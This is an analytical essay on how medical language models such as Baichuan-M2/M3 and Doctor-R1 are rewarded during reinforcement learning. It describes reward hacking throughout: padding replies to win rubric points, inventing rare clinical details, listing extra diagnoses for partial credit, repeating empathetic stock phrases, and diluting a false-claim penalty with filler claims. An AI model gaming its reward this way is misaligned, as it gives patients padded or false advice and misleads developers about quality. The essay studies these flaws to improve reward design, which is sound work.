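During the rubric stage, the team noticed that M2's replies tended to "cover everything", which made them repetitive and tiring to read. The reward makes this likely. The policy never sees the rubric, so it has to guess what the criteria are. Let $q$ be the probability that the rubric rewards a particular remark, and $w$ the weight of that criterion. Adding the remark raises the expected reward by

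$$\frac{q\,w}{\sum_i |w_i|},$$

which is positive however small $q$ is, as long as no negative criterion applies. Without a cost for length, the best strategy is to include everything that might earn points and won't lose any.

The usual version of GRPO has its own length bias because it averages the update over each reply's tokens. A bad reply of 1,600 tokens gets a quarter as much correction per token as an equally bad reply of 400. M2's version removes this bias by dividing by a fixed maximum length instead, so the drift probably came from the rubrics.

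The team responded with a bonus for short replies. If a reply is $L$ tokens long, the bonus is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{L}},$$

which is 0.2 at 400 tokens and 0.1 at 1,600. The reply gets it only under two conditions. The group of replies to the same prompt must be good enough overall, and this reply must score well within the group. Otherwise the model could collect a large bonus for a very short, useless answer.

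The text puts the cutoff at the 80th percentile of the group's rubric scores, but the formula uses the 0.2 quantile, which is the 20th percentile. Suppose five replies to the coughing man score 0.62, 0.69, 0.88, 0.88 and 1.00, and the quality threshold, which Baichuan hasn't published, is 0.6. At the 20th percentile the cutoff is about 0.68, so four replies get the bonus, including the one with the needless antibiotic. At the 80th percentile it is about 0.91, so only the perfect reply gets the bonus. The team probably used the 20th percentile, because the text also says the bonus goes to replies in the "top 80th percentile", which fits the formula better.

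The bonus also discourages padding least in replies that are already long. Adding a 50-token remark to a 400-token reply reduces the bonus by about 0.011. If the remark might earn the three points for acknowledging worry, it is worth adding only if the chance of earning them exceeds about 10%. In a 1,600-token reply, the same remark reduces the bonus by only about 0.0015, so it is worth adding if the chance is just over 1%.

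In the team's test on part of HealthBench, replies became shorter while scores continued to rise. But the finished model can still be exhaustive. *Baichuan-M2* includes the model's answer to a junior doctor who asked whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin from 16 units to 20. M2 recommended 18, then also covered ketone tests, insulin pumps, an anaesthesia consultation for the delivery, a draft note for the patient's file and the option of splitting the dose between bedtime and 3 a.m. The team presents this answer as an example of completeness.

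*Baichuan-M3* also explains why M2 invented details. After M2 met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details that could earn the remaining points but were more likely to be false.

Other groups have since found the same problem in different models. In the medical training run with the stronger verifier in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original model's reply on 78.4%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) traces this to the balance of the criteria. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including particular content, and the share of those criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The model got worse at meeting the criteria that required something to be absent.

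*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical consultation. Training on summed rubric points raised coverage but lowered scores on physicians' criteria. This happened with both model sizes and in every repetition. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

The judges in these comparisons were language models, so doctors might disagree with them. But if automatic judges have a bias here, it probably favours longer replies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on one set of medical questions and three places higher in six-turn conversations. Some of the longer answers may have been better. Still, judges with this tendency rated the model from before the rubric training higher, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

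Much of the extra text seems unnecessary even for meeting the rubric. After *Eat Your Precision* (2026) added a precision term to the usual reward for covering the criteria, medical replies became 2.1 times shorter and covered almost as much of the rubric.

Rubric rewards don't always lengthen replies. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer fell from 683 tokens before training to 425 with rubrics written by people, and to 364 with the paper's own more general criteria. So the change in length depends on how developers write and combine the criteria. M2's length bonus counters longer replies without changing the criteria.

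### Rewarding one reply at a time

The team graded single replies within fragments of dialogue partly because the simulated patient sometimes repeated itself, went on too long or swapped roles with the doctor. Such errors accumulate over a long conversation, and a single score at the end would not separate them from the model's own mistakes. With fragments, the team could discard the incoherent parts and keep the rest. Frequent feedback on short passages also made training more stable and efficient.

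But this does not reward the overall line of questioning. Liu and colleagues showed why that matters by testing questioning separately from diagnosis. Three models each questioned simulated patients for five rounds, and OpenAI's o1-preview made a diagnosis from each transcript. It was right in 50.0% of cases when GPT-4o-mini had asked the questions, 48.1% with GPT-4o and 43.9% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude had asked more about the details of symptoms the patient had already mentioned, and less about other symptoms and family or medical history. The team suspects that this explains the lower accuracy, but the evidence is only a correlation across three models.

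Each of those questions could be reasonable on its own, so asking the woman whether the burning is sharp or dull, and then how long it lasts, might earn full marks both times. M2's rubric generator receives the preceding conversation, so it could reward moving on to her medical history. But no later score penalizes the model for reaching a diagnosis without learning about the ulcer.

The same limit applies to patient experience. The judge grades each reply before the simulated patient responds to it, so the patient's reaction doesn't change that reply's reward. The simulator's "feeling" types are supposed to react badly to a curt doctor, and a patient's withdrawal would be a useful sign that something had gone wrong, but it only becomes part of the context for the next reply.

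## Doctor-R1's reward for each turn and for the final diagnosis

Doctor-R1's judge scores every turn on the same eight qualities, whereas Baichuan-M2's uses a new checklist each time. Doctor-R1 also trains on whole consultations of up to ten turns rather than fragments. *ResidencyRL* (2026), a later paper on reinforcement learning in simulated clinics, draws the same contrast between the two models. Lai and colleagues presented Doctor-R1 at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

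### Three copies of Qwen3-8B

At each turn, the doctor model writes private reasoning, then asks one question or, if it has enough information, gives a diagnosis and a recommendation. The judge scores the turn, and the simulated patient answers. This repeats until the doctor model gives a diagnosis or runs out of turns.

The patient is instructed to behave like a real person, with hesitation and emotion, and to disclose important facts gradually. In one case from Lai and colleagues, a frustrated 57-year-old woman with stomach cancer complains of abdominal pain and mentions vomiting blood only when the doctor asks about blood in her stool. M2's simulator checks each answer against the case file, whereas Doctor-R1's team filtered finished dialogues and discarded 13.82% of them. In one discarded dialogue, the doctor named a possible cause of the patient's dizziness, and the patient immediately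 talked as if the diagnosis were certain.

The doctor model also gets hints from a store of past turns that earned high rewards. A search ranks the stored turns by their similarity to the current conversation plus half their reward, so a turn with similarity 0.70 and reward 0.9 ranks above one with similarity 0.80 and reward 0.4. After further filtering, two stored turns go into the doctor model's prompt. For a four-year-old boy who had crying fits and ignored instructions, a stored case about ringing in the ears led the model to ask about his hearing, which was the actual problem. If the judge overrates a reply, however, that reply may later appear in the prompt as an example.

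The doctor, the patient and the judge all start from Qwen3-8B, and training changes only the doctor, so the three could share blind spots. Suppose Qwen3-8B underestimated how often angina feels like burning. The doctor model might tell the woman with the burning chest that she has reflux, the patient would have no reason to object, and the judge could score the reply as accurate. Training would then make the mistake more common. Missing questions would be even harder to catch, because a judge that doesn't connect her symptoms with her heart won't penalize the doctor for failing to ask about exertion. Jargon could also go unchallenged, because a simulated patient with the same vocabulary as the doctor model is unlikely to ask what "angina" means.

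Some information does come from outside Qwen3-8B, because the judge receives a human doctor's reply for reference and the final reward uses a known diagnosis. Spotting a mistake with a reference reply is also easier than avoiding it without one. But a simulated conversation can go differently from the recorded one, and the paper doesn't explain how the team matched the human doctor's replies to the simulated turns. The judge's rankings also agreed only weakly with those of two physicians.

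### Eight scores for every turn

The judge writes a short analysis and then scores each quality from −5 to +5. The last column of the table shows how much the reward rises when one score goes from 0 to 5 and the others stay the same.

| Quality | What earns a high score | Weight | Gain from 0 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Identifies risks and gives safe guidance | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Reasoning | Private reasoning is logical and medically sound | 1.0 | 0.16 |
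| Medical accuracy | The facts in the reply are correct | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Information gathering | Asks the question most needed to assess urgency | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Faithfulness | Agrees with the human doctor's advice | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Completeness | Addresses the patient's concerns and gives useful next steps | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Empathy and clarity | Uses simple, reassuring, compassionate language | 0.5 | 0.08 |
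| Humility | Is as confident as the evidence allows | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The weights add up to 6.2. If $S_i$ is the score for quality $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the reward for the turn is

$$R_{\text{turn}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{5 \sum_i w_i} = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{31},$$

unless a veto applies. Dividing by 31 keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Empathy and clarity share one score, which has 8% of the weight, so the judge can't directly reward one separately from the other. Raising this score from 0 to 5 adds 2.5/31, or 0.08, while the same improvement in accuracy adds 0.16. The doctor model's instructions ask for targeted questions and a professional diagnosis, but don't mention kindness. During reinforcement learning, the pressure to be kind therefore comes mainly from this score and from the stored turns that earned high rewards.

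Doctor-R1's reward gives reasoning twice the weight of empathy, although the patient never reads the reasoning. HuatuoGPT-o1's reward requires the model to reason but does not score the content of that reasoning. Scoring the reasoning could help Doctor-R1 ask better questions, but it could also teach the model to write unsound reasoning that Qwen3-8B scores highly.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of qualities. One passage in its appendix describes five weighted dimensions and raw scores from −10 to 10, while the main text, the table of weights and the judge's instructions all have eight. A published example shows that eight is correct, because its eight scores give a weighted sum of 22.3, and 22.3/31 is 0.719, the reward the paper reports.

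### The veto

With a plain weighted sum, a reply could make up for dangerous advice by being accurate and polite. Lai and colleagues therefore override the sum in two situations:

$$R_{\text{turn}} = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if the safety score is negative} \\ -0.75 & \text{otherwise, if the reasoning or accuracy score is negative} \\ \sum_i w_i S_i / 31 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One of their examples is a patient who has had bronchitis for a month, with yellow sputum, weight loss and exposure to mould. The patient has taken over-the-counter medicines but hasn't named them. The model asked whether humidifiers or steam had helped, and whether the patient had chest tightness or wheezing. The judge approved of the medical reasoning but objected that the model had not asked which medicines the patient was taking. It gave these scores:

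- safety −2
- reasoning 3
- accuracy 4
- information gathering 1
- faithfulness 3
- completeness 1
- empathy 1
- humility 2

The weighted sum is

$$-2 + 3 + 4 + 0.8 + 2.1 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 10.1,$$

so without the veto the reward would be 10.1/31, or +0.33. With the veto it is −1.0.

GRPO depends on the gap in reward between this reply and a better one. Suppose another reply asked about the medicines and scored +2 for safety, with the other scores unchanged, for a reward of 0.45. The gap would be 0.13 without the veto and 1.45 with it, so the veto increases the penalty for not asking about the medicines roughly elevenfold.

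This makes the veto the part of Doctor-R1's reward best suited to catching unsupported advice. Doctor-R1's judge assesses safety at every turn, whereas M2's rubric can penalise a missing safety question only if the generator writes a criterion for it. But the judge still has to identify the missing question without such a criterion, and it may apply the veto too early. In the bronchitis case, for example, the model was still gathering information and could have asked about medicines in the next turn. Its instructions allow only one question at a time, so a strict judge could veto almost any opening question because another one had not yet been asked.

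The veto also makes the reward depend heavily on whether the safety score is 0 or −1. In the bronchitis case, a safety score of 0 would have given a reward of 0.39, and a score of −1 would have given −1.0. That difference is more than eight times as large as the effect of raising the empathy score from −5 to +5. All negative safety scores give the same reward, so forgetting to ask about medicines and telling the woman with angina to take an antacid would both get −1.0. If every reply in a group gets a negative safety score, the model can't learn from that group which reply was least dangerous.

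The judge's instructions also conflict with the doctor model's. They list recommending specific medications, alongside incorrect diagnoses and harmful treatments, as an example of behaviour that scores −5 for safety, yet the doctor model is instructed to give a treatment plan. A judge that followed its instructions literally would veto aspirin for the woman with angina whether or not the model had asked about her ulcer. This would keep the model from giving unsupported advice, but it wouldn't teach the model which question to ask before recommending aspirin.

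The table shows all four cases for which the paper gives a full set of scores. The third column is the weighted sum divided by 31.

| Case | Main fault, according to the judge | Without veto | Actual reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bronchitis | Didn't ask about current medicines | 0.33 | −1.0 |
| Slipped disc with severe pain | Didn't check for bladder or bowel problems, a sign of nerve compression that needs urgent treatment | 0.30 | −1.0 |
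| Suspected narrowing of a kidney artery | Ignored the patient's request for an alternative to imaging | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Question about switching brands of a medicine | Invented medical history and missed the difference between child and adult versions | −0.73 | −1.0 |

The veto matters most in the first two cases, where the replies were medically sensible apart from an omission. It changes little in the last case, where the reply already scored very low.

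### Adding the final diagnosis

The final reward is 1.0 if the main diagnosis or recommendation matches the reference, 0.5 if it is partly right and 0 if it is wrong. A reply that calls reflux the most likely cause of the woman's burning chest but includes angina as a possibility could get 0.5. Partial credit is fairer than giving 0 to every partly right answer, but it gives the model an incentive to list extra diseases. Hua and colleagues' pathology model exploited a similar incentive by adding rare diseases to every case.

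Lai and colleagues want the policy to maximise the cumulative reward, but they don't give a formula for combining the turn rewards with the final one. This matters a great deal. Suppose the rewards are simply added up and each sensible question earns 0.6. A model that asks two questions and then gives the right diagnosis in a turn also worth 0.6 gets

$$3 \times 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.8.$$

If the rewards were simply summed, a model that asked nine questions and then gave a wrong diagnosis would get 5.4 for the questions, and a total of 4.4 even if the last turn triggered the safety veto. A plain sum would therefore encourage Doctor-R1 to prolong the consultation, whereas HuatuoGPT-o1's reward favors guessing over asking. Averaging the turn rewards, or giving the diagnosis much more weight, would avoid this. If each turn's update depends only on that turn's reward, the model has no incentive to prolong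 the consultation, but the diagnosis then doesn't affect how it learns to ask questions.

Raising the empathy score from 0 to 5 in all ten turns would also add 0.81 to a plain sum of the rewards, almost as much as a correct diagnosis. Early in training, the model started repeating empathetic statements that contained little information. The team adjusted the veto and the weights in response, and reviewed about 50 high-reward dialogues by hand each day. It reports that later reviews confirmed the fix.

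Under the published weights, a reply that scores 5 for safety, empathy and humility and 0 for everything else gets 0.32, and a negative reasoning score would reduce that to −0.75. So sympathy alone can't earn a high reward. But if all the replies in a group are equally good medically, the one with an extra sympathetic sentence gets the highest reward. That sentence improves the consultation only if it says something useful to the patient.

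### High scores for flawed consultations

The kidney-artery case is the most revealing of the four because the model received a high reward, 0.72, despite ignoring the patient's request. The patient, a 37-year-old woman with high blood pressure, had refused imaging for privacy reasons and asked for alternatives. The model asked about kidney function tests, pain and swelling, but didn't mention her refusal. The judge marked the response down for this, giving it 3 for completeness and 2 for empathy. With 5 for both, the reward would have been 0.81, so ignoring her request lowered the reward by at most 0.09.

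The judge also seems to have missed an error in the same reply. The model's private reasoning includes sotalol among the patient's medicines, but the published case summary lists metoprolol and doesn't mention sotalol. Both drugs slow the heart, and a model could easily confuse them. The judge gave the reasoning 4 out of 5 and didn't mention the discrepancy in its critique. The full case might include sotalol, and the same judge did catch the invented history in the question about brands. Still, two copies of one model could both overlook this kind of mistake.

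In another published comparison, several models question a 35-year-old man who has coughed up half a litre of bright red blood. Baichuan-M2 asks about the amount and, as soon as he answers, tells him to call the emergency number. Doctor-R1 learns the amount and then asks two more questions, about earlier lung disease and about injuries or blood thinners, before sending him to hospital. The evaluation printed beside the conversations gives M2 0.40 and Doctor-R1 0.90. It faults M2 for not asking about injuries and blood thinners and for showing no empathy.

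That seems backwards for someone who is bleeding heavily. Hospital staff can ask about blood thinners once he arrives, and M2 sends him there sooner. The evaluation also credits Doctor-R1 with finding out how much blood there was, but in the printed conversation the model asked only how long the bleeding had lasted, and the simulated patient volunteered the amount.

As with M2, the judge scores each turn without the patient's reply to it. The patient's confusion or disagreement can therefore affect only the scores of later turns, and if it comes after the last turn, it affects no score. The final reward depends only on how well the diagnosis or recommendation matches a reference. If the woman with angina thinks the word means a kind of indigestion, stays at home and has a heart attack, the model still gets 1.0. Rewarding the model for her recovery would require follow-up data from real patients,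 or a simulator that could predict what she does after the conversation and how that affects her health.

### Other ways to score a consultation

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also trained on simulated consultations of up to ten turns. Their model, DoctorAgent-RL, and its simulated patient both start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their reward avoids an automatic judge for the diagnosis and advice, because the team wanted to prevent reward hacking. It has three parts:

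- **Accuracy:** up to 5 points for the diagnosis and 5 for the recommendation, depending on how many words they share with the reference.
- **Information:** 1 point for each question the patient answers normally, and −2 for each one the patient refuses to answer.
- **Rules:** −2 for a question in the wrong format, and −5 for not reaching a diagnosis within the turn limit.

The accuracy part uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. A persuasive tone can't raise this score, but the measure has serious faults of its own, as these invented examples show:

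| Reference | Model's answer | F1 | Points out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myocardial infarction | Heart attack | 0 | 0 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | Viral pneumonia | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Do not take aspirin | Take aspirin | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| Go to hospital now | Please don't panic, but go to hospital now | 0.67 | 3.3 |

A correct synonym earns no points, and advice that could harm the woman with the ulcer scores the same as good advice with a reassuring phrase added. The reward has no term for empathy or clarity, and extra words of comfort or explanation in the recommendation usually lower the score because the reference is unlikely to contain them.

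Nine answered questions are worth 9 points, almost as much as a perfect diagnosis and recommendation together. To discourage needless questions, Feng and colleagues limited each training consultation to a random number of turns between two and ten and told the model how many remained. In their tests, the model used 8.6 turns on average, compared with 3.8 for GPT-4o. They see this as thorough questioning. The model already averaged 9.0 turns after fine-tuning, before it had received any reward, so the points for answered questions probably don't explain its long consultations.

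PulseMind, a model that reads medical images as well as text, has a reward based on comparisons instead of scores. In *PulseMind*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an automatic judge compare each reply with the replies of five other models on proactiveness, accuracy, usefulness and language quality. The reward is the share of these 20 comparisons that the reply wins.

All four qualities have equal weight, and a low score on one does not override the others. A reply that beat all five rivals on proactiveness, usefulness and language but lost every comparison on accuracy would get 0.75, while one that won only on accuracy would get 0.25. Doctor-R1's judge would give the first reply −0.75 or −1.0 if it recognised an error serious enough for a negative score.

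Xu and colleagues chose comparisons because absolute scores hardly separated the models. On a five-point scale, seven models all averaged between 4.01 and 4.35. Fifty medical experts who reviewed a sample of the automatic judgements agreed with about 86% of the comparisons but only 51.5% of the absolute scores. Part of that gap is expected, since it's easier to disagree with a precise score than with a verdict that one reply is better. But the low agreement on absolute scores is a reason for caution about Doctor-R1, because its veto depends on whether an absolute score falls just above or just below zero.

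Comparisons have a different weakness, which is that they reward a reply for being better than its rivals even if its advice is unsafe. If all five rival models recommend an antacid to the woman with the burning chest, a reply with the same advice can win on usefulness and language, and may even win on accuracy by explaining reflux better.

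## Baichuan-M3's added reward against false medical claims

Baichuan-M2's reward pushed the model towards rare clinical details that were more likely to be false, and its judge had no medical sources to check them against. *Baichuan-M3* reports that when M2's replies were checked against such sources, 5.7% of the claims were wrong, and there was too little evidence to judge another 5.4%. M3's reward therefore has a second part, which depends on whether the statements in a reply are true.

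### Checking a reply claim by claim

M3 keeps M2's way of scoring replies against rubrics. A separate system, the fact verifier, runs in parallel and handles each reply in four steps:

1. A small language model splits the reply into atomic claims, each a single fact that makes sense on its own. It replaces pronouns with the things they refer to and drops repeats and fragments too vague to check.
2. A search agent looks for evidence in authoritative sources such as clinical guidelines, and keeps searching until it judges the evidence sufficient.
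3. The agent labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain.
4. The system stores the label and reuses it when the claim comes up again.

If M3 told the woman with the burning chest that vitamin E capsules would clear her arteries, the agent should label the claim refuted.

GPT-5 was too slow to extract claims during training, so the team trained an 8B model to imitate it. The small model finds 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 finds, up from 30.5% before it was trained to imitate GPT-5, so more than a quarter of them still go unchecked. GPT-5's list lacks 45.6% of the claims the small model extracts. Some of these may be real claims that GPT-5 overlooked, and others may be things the reply never stated. The team reports no comparison between the verifier's labels and doctors' judgement.

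Storing the labels makes the method practical, because one round of training can produce thousands of claims. Replies to the same patient often contain the same claims in different words, so the system reuses labels for claims that are identical or similar in meaning. As more labels were stored, the share of claims that could reuse one rose from under 40% to about 80%, which cut external searches by about 85%.

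The team admits that matching by meaning causes errors, and gives doses as its example. "Adults can take up to 4 g of paracetamol a day" and "adults can take up to 6 g of paracetamol a day" are nearly identical sentences. If the system treats them as equivalent, it will label the second "supported" even though 6 g is an overdose. The team relies on a later noise-filtering step to catch such errors, but that step also groups claims by similarity of meaning, so it could merge the same two doses again.

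### Turning the labels into a penalty

The simplest way to use the labels would be to subtract the share of false claims from the task reward $R_{\text{task}}$, which is the rubric score between 0 and 1:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{false}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The team describes two ways a model can exploit this reward. It can keep a false claim and add many true but useless ones, which lowers the share of claims that are false. It can also write less and avoid difficult reasoning, so that it makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

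Against padding, M3's version first merges claims with similar meanings, so that repeating a true statement in new words doesn't help. It then gives each remaining claim $k$ a weight $w_k$ and computes

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $b_k$ is 1 for a refuted or uncertain claim and 0 for a supported one. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

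The published weights don't obviously penalize errors in the core of the diagnosis more than errors in marginal remarks, although they are supposed to. A claim's weight is its similarity to the sentence in the reply that it resembles most. A trivial remark with a sentence to itself would therefore get a weight close to 1, while a wrong dose in the middle of a long sentence could get less. The formula also doesn't stop the model from padding its reply with different facts. If one of 20 equally weighted claims is false, the penalty is 0.05, and adding 20 unrelated true claims with the same weight halves it.

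To keep the model from becoming too cautious, the team applies the penalty only when the reply already does well on the rubric:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.20}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate $\lambda$ is almost 0 when the task reward is below 0.75 and almost 1 when it is above 0.95.

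Take the man who has been coughing for ten days, and suppose each reply makes 20 equally weighted claims, one of which is that honey kills the virus. With the invented rubric used for M2, the rewards would be:

| Reply | Task reward | Gate | Final reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect apart from the honey | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Also leaves out the acknowledgement of his worry | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
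| Also recommends a needless antibiotic | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Also misses the cause | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

Each of the last three rows adds one fault to the first reply. The fact verifier catches the false claim about honey, which the rubric alone misses, but the same claim is not penalized in the two worst replies. The team accepts this so that the model can learn to reason before it is pushed to avoid false claims. As a result, training hardly discourages false claims on hard cases, where M3's rubric score stays below 0.75.

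The gate also rises so steeply around 0.85 that a reply with a higher task reward can get a lower final reward. If 20% of the weighted claims are false, a task reward of 0.80 leads to a final reward of 0.78, while a task reward of 0.90 leads to 0.72. This can happen once more than 8% of the weighted claims are false. Refuted and uncertain claims together made up 11% of M2's total, so this would not be rare in a model like M2.

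### What the penalty achieved

The team trained three versions from the same intermediate model for about 300 steps. With the rubric reward alone, the HealthBench score rose to about 0.68, but the rate of false claims also rose, to 8%. A constant penalty lowered that rate but severely reduced the HealthBench score. M3's formula lowered the rate to about 3.5% and kept the score at about 0.665. This is good evidence that M3's formula beats a constant penalty, but it doesn't show whether the gate or the merging and weighting of claims caused the improvement, because the team changed them together.

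The finished model scored 65.1 on HealthBench with the penalty and 66.2 without it, and the penalty cut refuted claims by nearly half. The table gives the percentage of claims with each label. The last column is Baichuan's "hallucination rate", which counts an uncertain claim as half a refuted one, so M3's 3.5% is 2.45 plus half of 2.07.

| Model | Refuted | Uncertain | False-claim rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
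| Baichuan-M2 | 5.73 | 5.43 | 8.4 |
| M3 without the fact penalty | 4.68 | 3.64 | 6.5 |
| M3 | 2.45 | 2.07 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2-High | 2.37 | 2.78 | 3.8 |

These figures come from replies to HealthBench tasks, written without search tools. For this test the team used a stricter form of the fact verifier, in which GPT-5 extracted the claims and the verifier ran a new search for each one, so the problem with stored doses doesn't affect the results. The test still favours M3, because M3 was trained against a faster version of the same verifier and GPT-5.2 was not. GPT-5.2 nevertheless had slightly fewer refuted claims, and M3 leads only because it had fewer uncertain ones.

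A low refuted rate per claim can still mean frequent errors when replies contain many claims. The 8B extractor found about 47 claims on average, presumably per reply, so a refuted rate of 2.45% means roughly one refuted claim per reply. The rate also counts a wrong date and a fatal dose equally. The team lists "rare high-risk errors" among M3's remaining problems, along with limited grounding in explicit medical sources.

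The team also checked whether M3's false claims matched what the model otherwise appeared to believe. With the penalty, the share of refuted claims that contradicted the model's own knowledge fell from 30.4% to 26.4%, while the share that agreed with it rose from 39.7% to 44.9%. The team concludes that the penalty mainly keeps the model within what it knows, instead of teaching it new facts. Multiplying these shares by the rates of refuted claims shows that both kinds of error became less common. False claims that contradicted the model's knowledge fell from about 1.4% of all claims to 0.6%, and those that agreed with it fell from about 1.9% to 1.1%. The second decrease may have occurred because M3 had learnt to leave out the kinds of detail that often turn out to be wrong.

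### The 3.3% announced for M4

In June 2026, Baichuan announced a rate of 3.3% for M4. *Baichuan-M4* gives no measurement method or sample size for this figure. The journalist 杨 (2026), in *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4*, relayed Baichuan's figures for other models on the same measure: 3.8% for GPT-5.5, 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 9.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If Baichuan measured M4 the same way as M3, M4's rate is only 0.2 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance.

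Baichuan's M3 Plus, released in January 2026, also had a lower rate, 2.6%, according to GMT8 Press' *After 9 days! Banchuan Intelligence has released a new model M3 Plus* (2026). DoNews' *百川智能* describes M3 Plus as an evidence-enhanced model, so it may have used medical sources while answering, unlike M3 in its test. It's hard to tell whether M4 is an improvement or a regression without knowing whether it could search during its test.

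M3 Plus introduced what Baichuan calls evidence anchoring, which M4 continues. The model has to tie each medical statement to a specific passage in a paper or guideline, because doctors often found that a cited paper was real but the passage was unrelated to the statement. On Baichuan's own test of 657 questions, M4 scored 90 for citation precision, which measures how accurate and free of padding the cited evidence is. The other systems scored between 44 and 56.

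### Rubrics that change during training

M2's fixed rubrics encouraged padding and stock phrases, which the fact penalty doesn't address. M3 keeps a core set of criteria based on the patient's question and adds a second set that changes according to what the model has recently written.

An automatic agent looks through high-scoring replies with hidden defects and drafts criteria against those defects. Human experts check the drafts. A new criterion enters the rubric only if the model breaks it often, and leaves once the model has stopped breaking it over several passes through the training data.

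If M3 began every reply to a worried patient with "I understand this must be worrying", for example, the agent could propose a criterion against reassurance that doesn't refer to the patient's own situation. That could improve patient experience in a way M2's true-or-false criterion for acknowledging worry could not. But the experts would have to agree that the stock phrase is a defect. Baichuan hasn't published the criteria it added. Once a criterion is retired, it no longer affects the reward, so the habit could return until it was common enough for the agent to detect. The team's ablations don't test the changing rubrics, so their contribution is unknown.

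### Training inquiry, tests and diagnosis separately

Baichuan used the changing rubrics and the fact penalty to train a model for health advice. It trained separate models for consultations and general reasoning, then merged all three. The merged model was first trained to imitate the specialists' replies, then trained by reinforcement learning on all their tasks, with a penalty for straying from the specialists. The imitation step used only tokens to which the merged model gave a lower probability than the specialist did. In a test that added health advice to the consultation model, this method scored 61.1 on HealthBench, compared with 58.6 for ordinary imitation. The consultation scores were almost the same, at 73.5 and 73.7 respectively. Baichuan doesn't specify whether the fact penalty also applied to consultations during the final reinforcement learning, so M3's factual accuracy in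 consultations may largely come from the advice model.

For the consultation model, the team divided each case into four stages: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward. Let $x_k$ be the conversation and instructions at stage $k$, $y_k$ the model's output and $p_{k+1}$ the next instruction. The next stage then starts from

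$$x_{k+1} = [x_k,\ y_k,\ p_{k+1}],$$

but only if a verifier gives the output at least a minimum score. Otherwise the team discards the case. This keeps the model from learning to build diagnoses on bad histories. The drawback is that it gets little practice at noticing that a history is bad. With a real patient, no verifier stops M3 from moving on to a diagnosis after forgetting to ask about the ulcer.

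Long consultations still need credit for individual questions. M3 uses a method called SPAR, which scores the whole consultation against a rubric and then reduces that score for any exchange with a fault. If $R$ is the score for the whole consultation and $\gamma_j$ the factor for exchange $j$, the advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unreduced scores in the group. The factor is 1 for an exchange without faults, about 0.1 for a severe fault such as repeating a question, and about 0.9 for a mild one such as stiff phrasing. If an exchange has several faults, only the worst counts.

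Suppose the model asks the woman with the burning chest nine questions, two of which repeat earlier ones, and the consultation scores 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The seven useful questions each get an advantage of +1.0, and the two repeats get

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8 - 0.7}{0.1} = -6.2.$$

A useful but stiffly worded question would get +0.2. The formula also restores the division by the standard deviation, which M2's training left out. The team wants this because it makes mild faults matter more once the model's consultations have become similar in quality.

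The team compared SPAR with simpler rewards. GPT-5 scored repetition and logic from the transcripts, and higher is better for the first three columns:

| Training | Avoids repetition | Logical order | Rubric score | Average turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 10.4 |
| GRPO, whole consultation only | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 21.7 |
| GRPO with a penalty on the whole consultation for repetition | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 20.9 |
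| SPAR | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 20.4 |

With GRPO alone, the model learned to collect more facts, partly by repeating questions. Penalising the whole consultation for these repeats nearly halved the logic score, because good questions lost reward too. SPAR avoided most of that drop and had the best rubric score. The model still asked its questions in a less logical order than it had before reinforcement learning, although the team describes SPAR as preserving logical coherence.

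### A patient who volunteers nothing

M3's simulated patient is designed to respond passively to the doctor's questions, because M2's proactive patients disrupted consultations and made the simulations hard to reproduce.

In 75% of sessions, the model starts the consultation from the beginning and has to draw out the patient's history. In the other 25%, it receives an excerpt from the middle of a consultation in which the patient interrupts, often with an anxious question about how serious the illness is or how to treat it. The model has to answer and then return to its own questions.

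The team does not show the simulator this excerpt because it was concerned that the simulator would copy the style and stop being passive. So if the woman interrupts to ask whether she is about to have a heart attack, the simulator that plays her from then on has no record of her question. M3 practises answering a frightened patient, and a judge can grade its answer. But it gets little practice at telling from her next reply whether the answer helped, or at regaining the trust of an offended patient. Unlike M2, M3 receives a reward for the whole conversation, so a patient's reactions could have influenced its training if the simulator had produced more of them.

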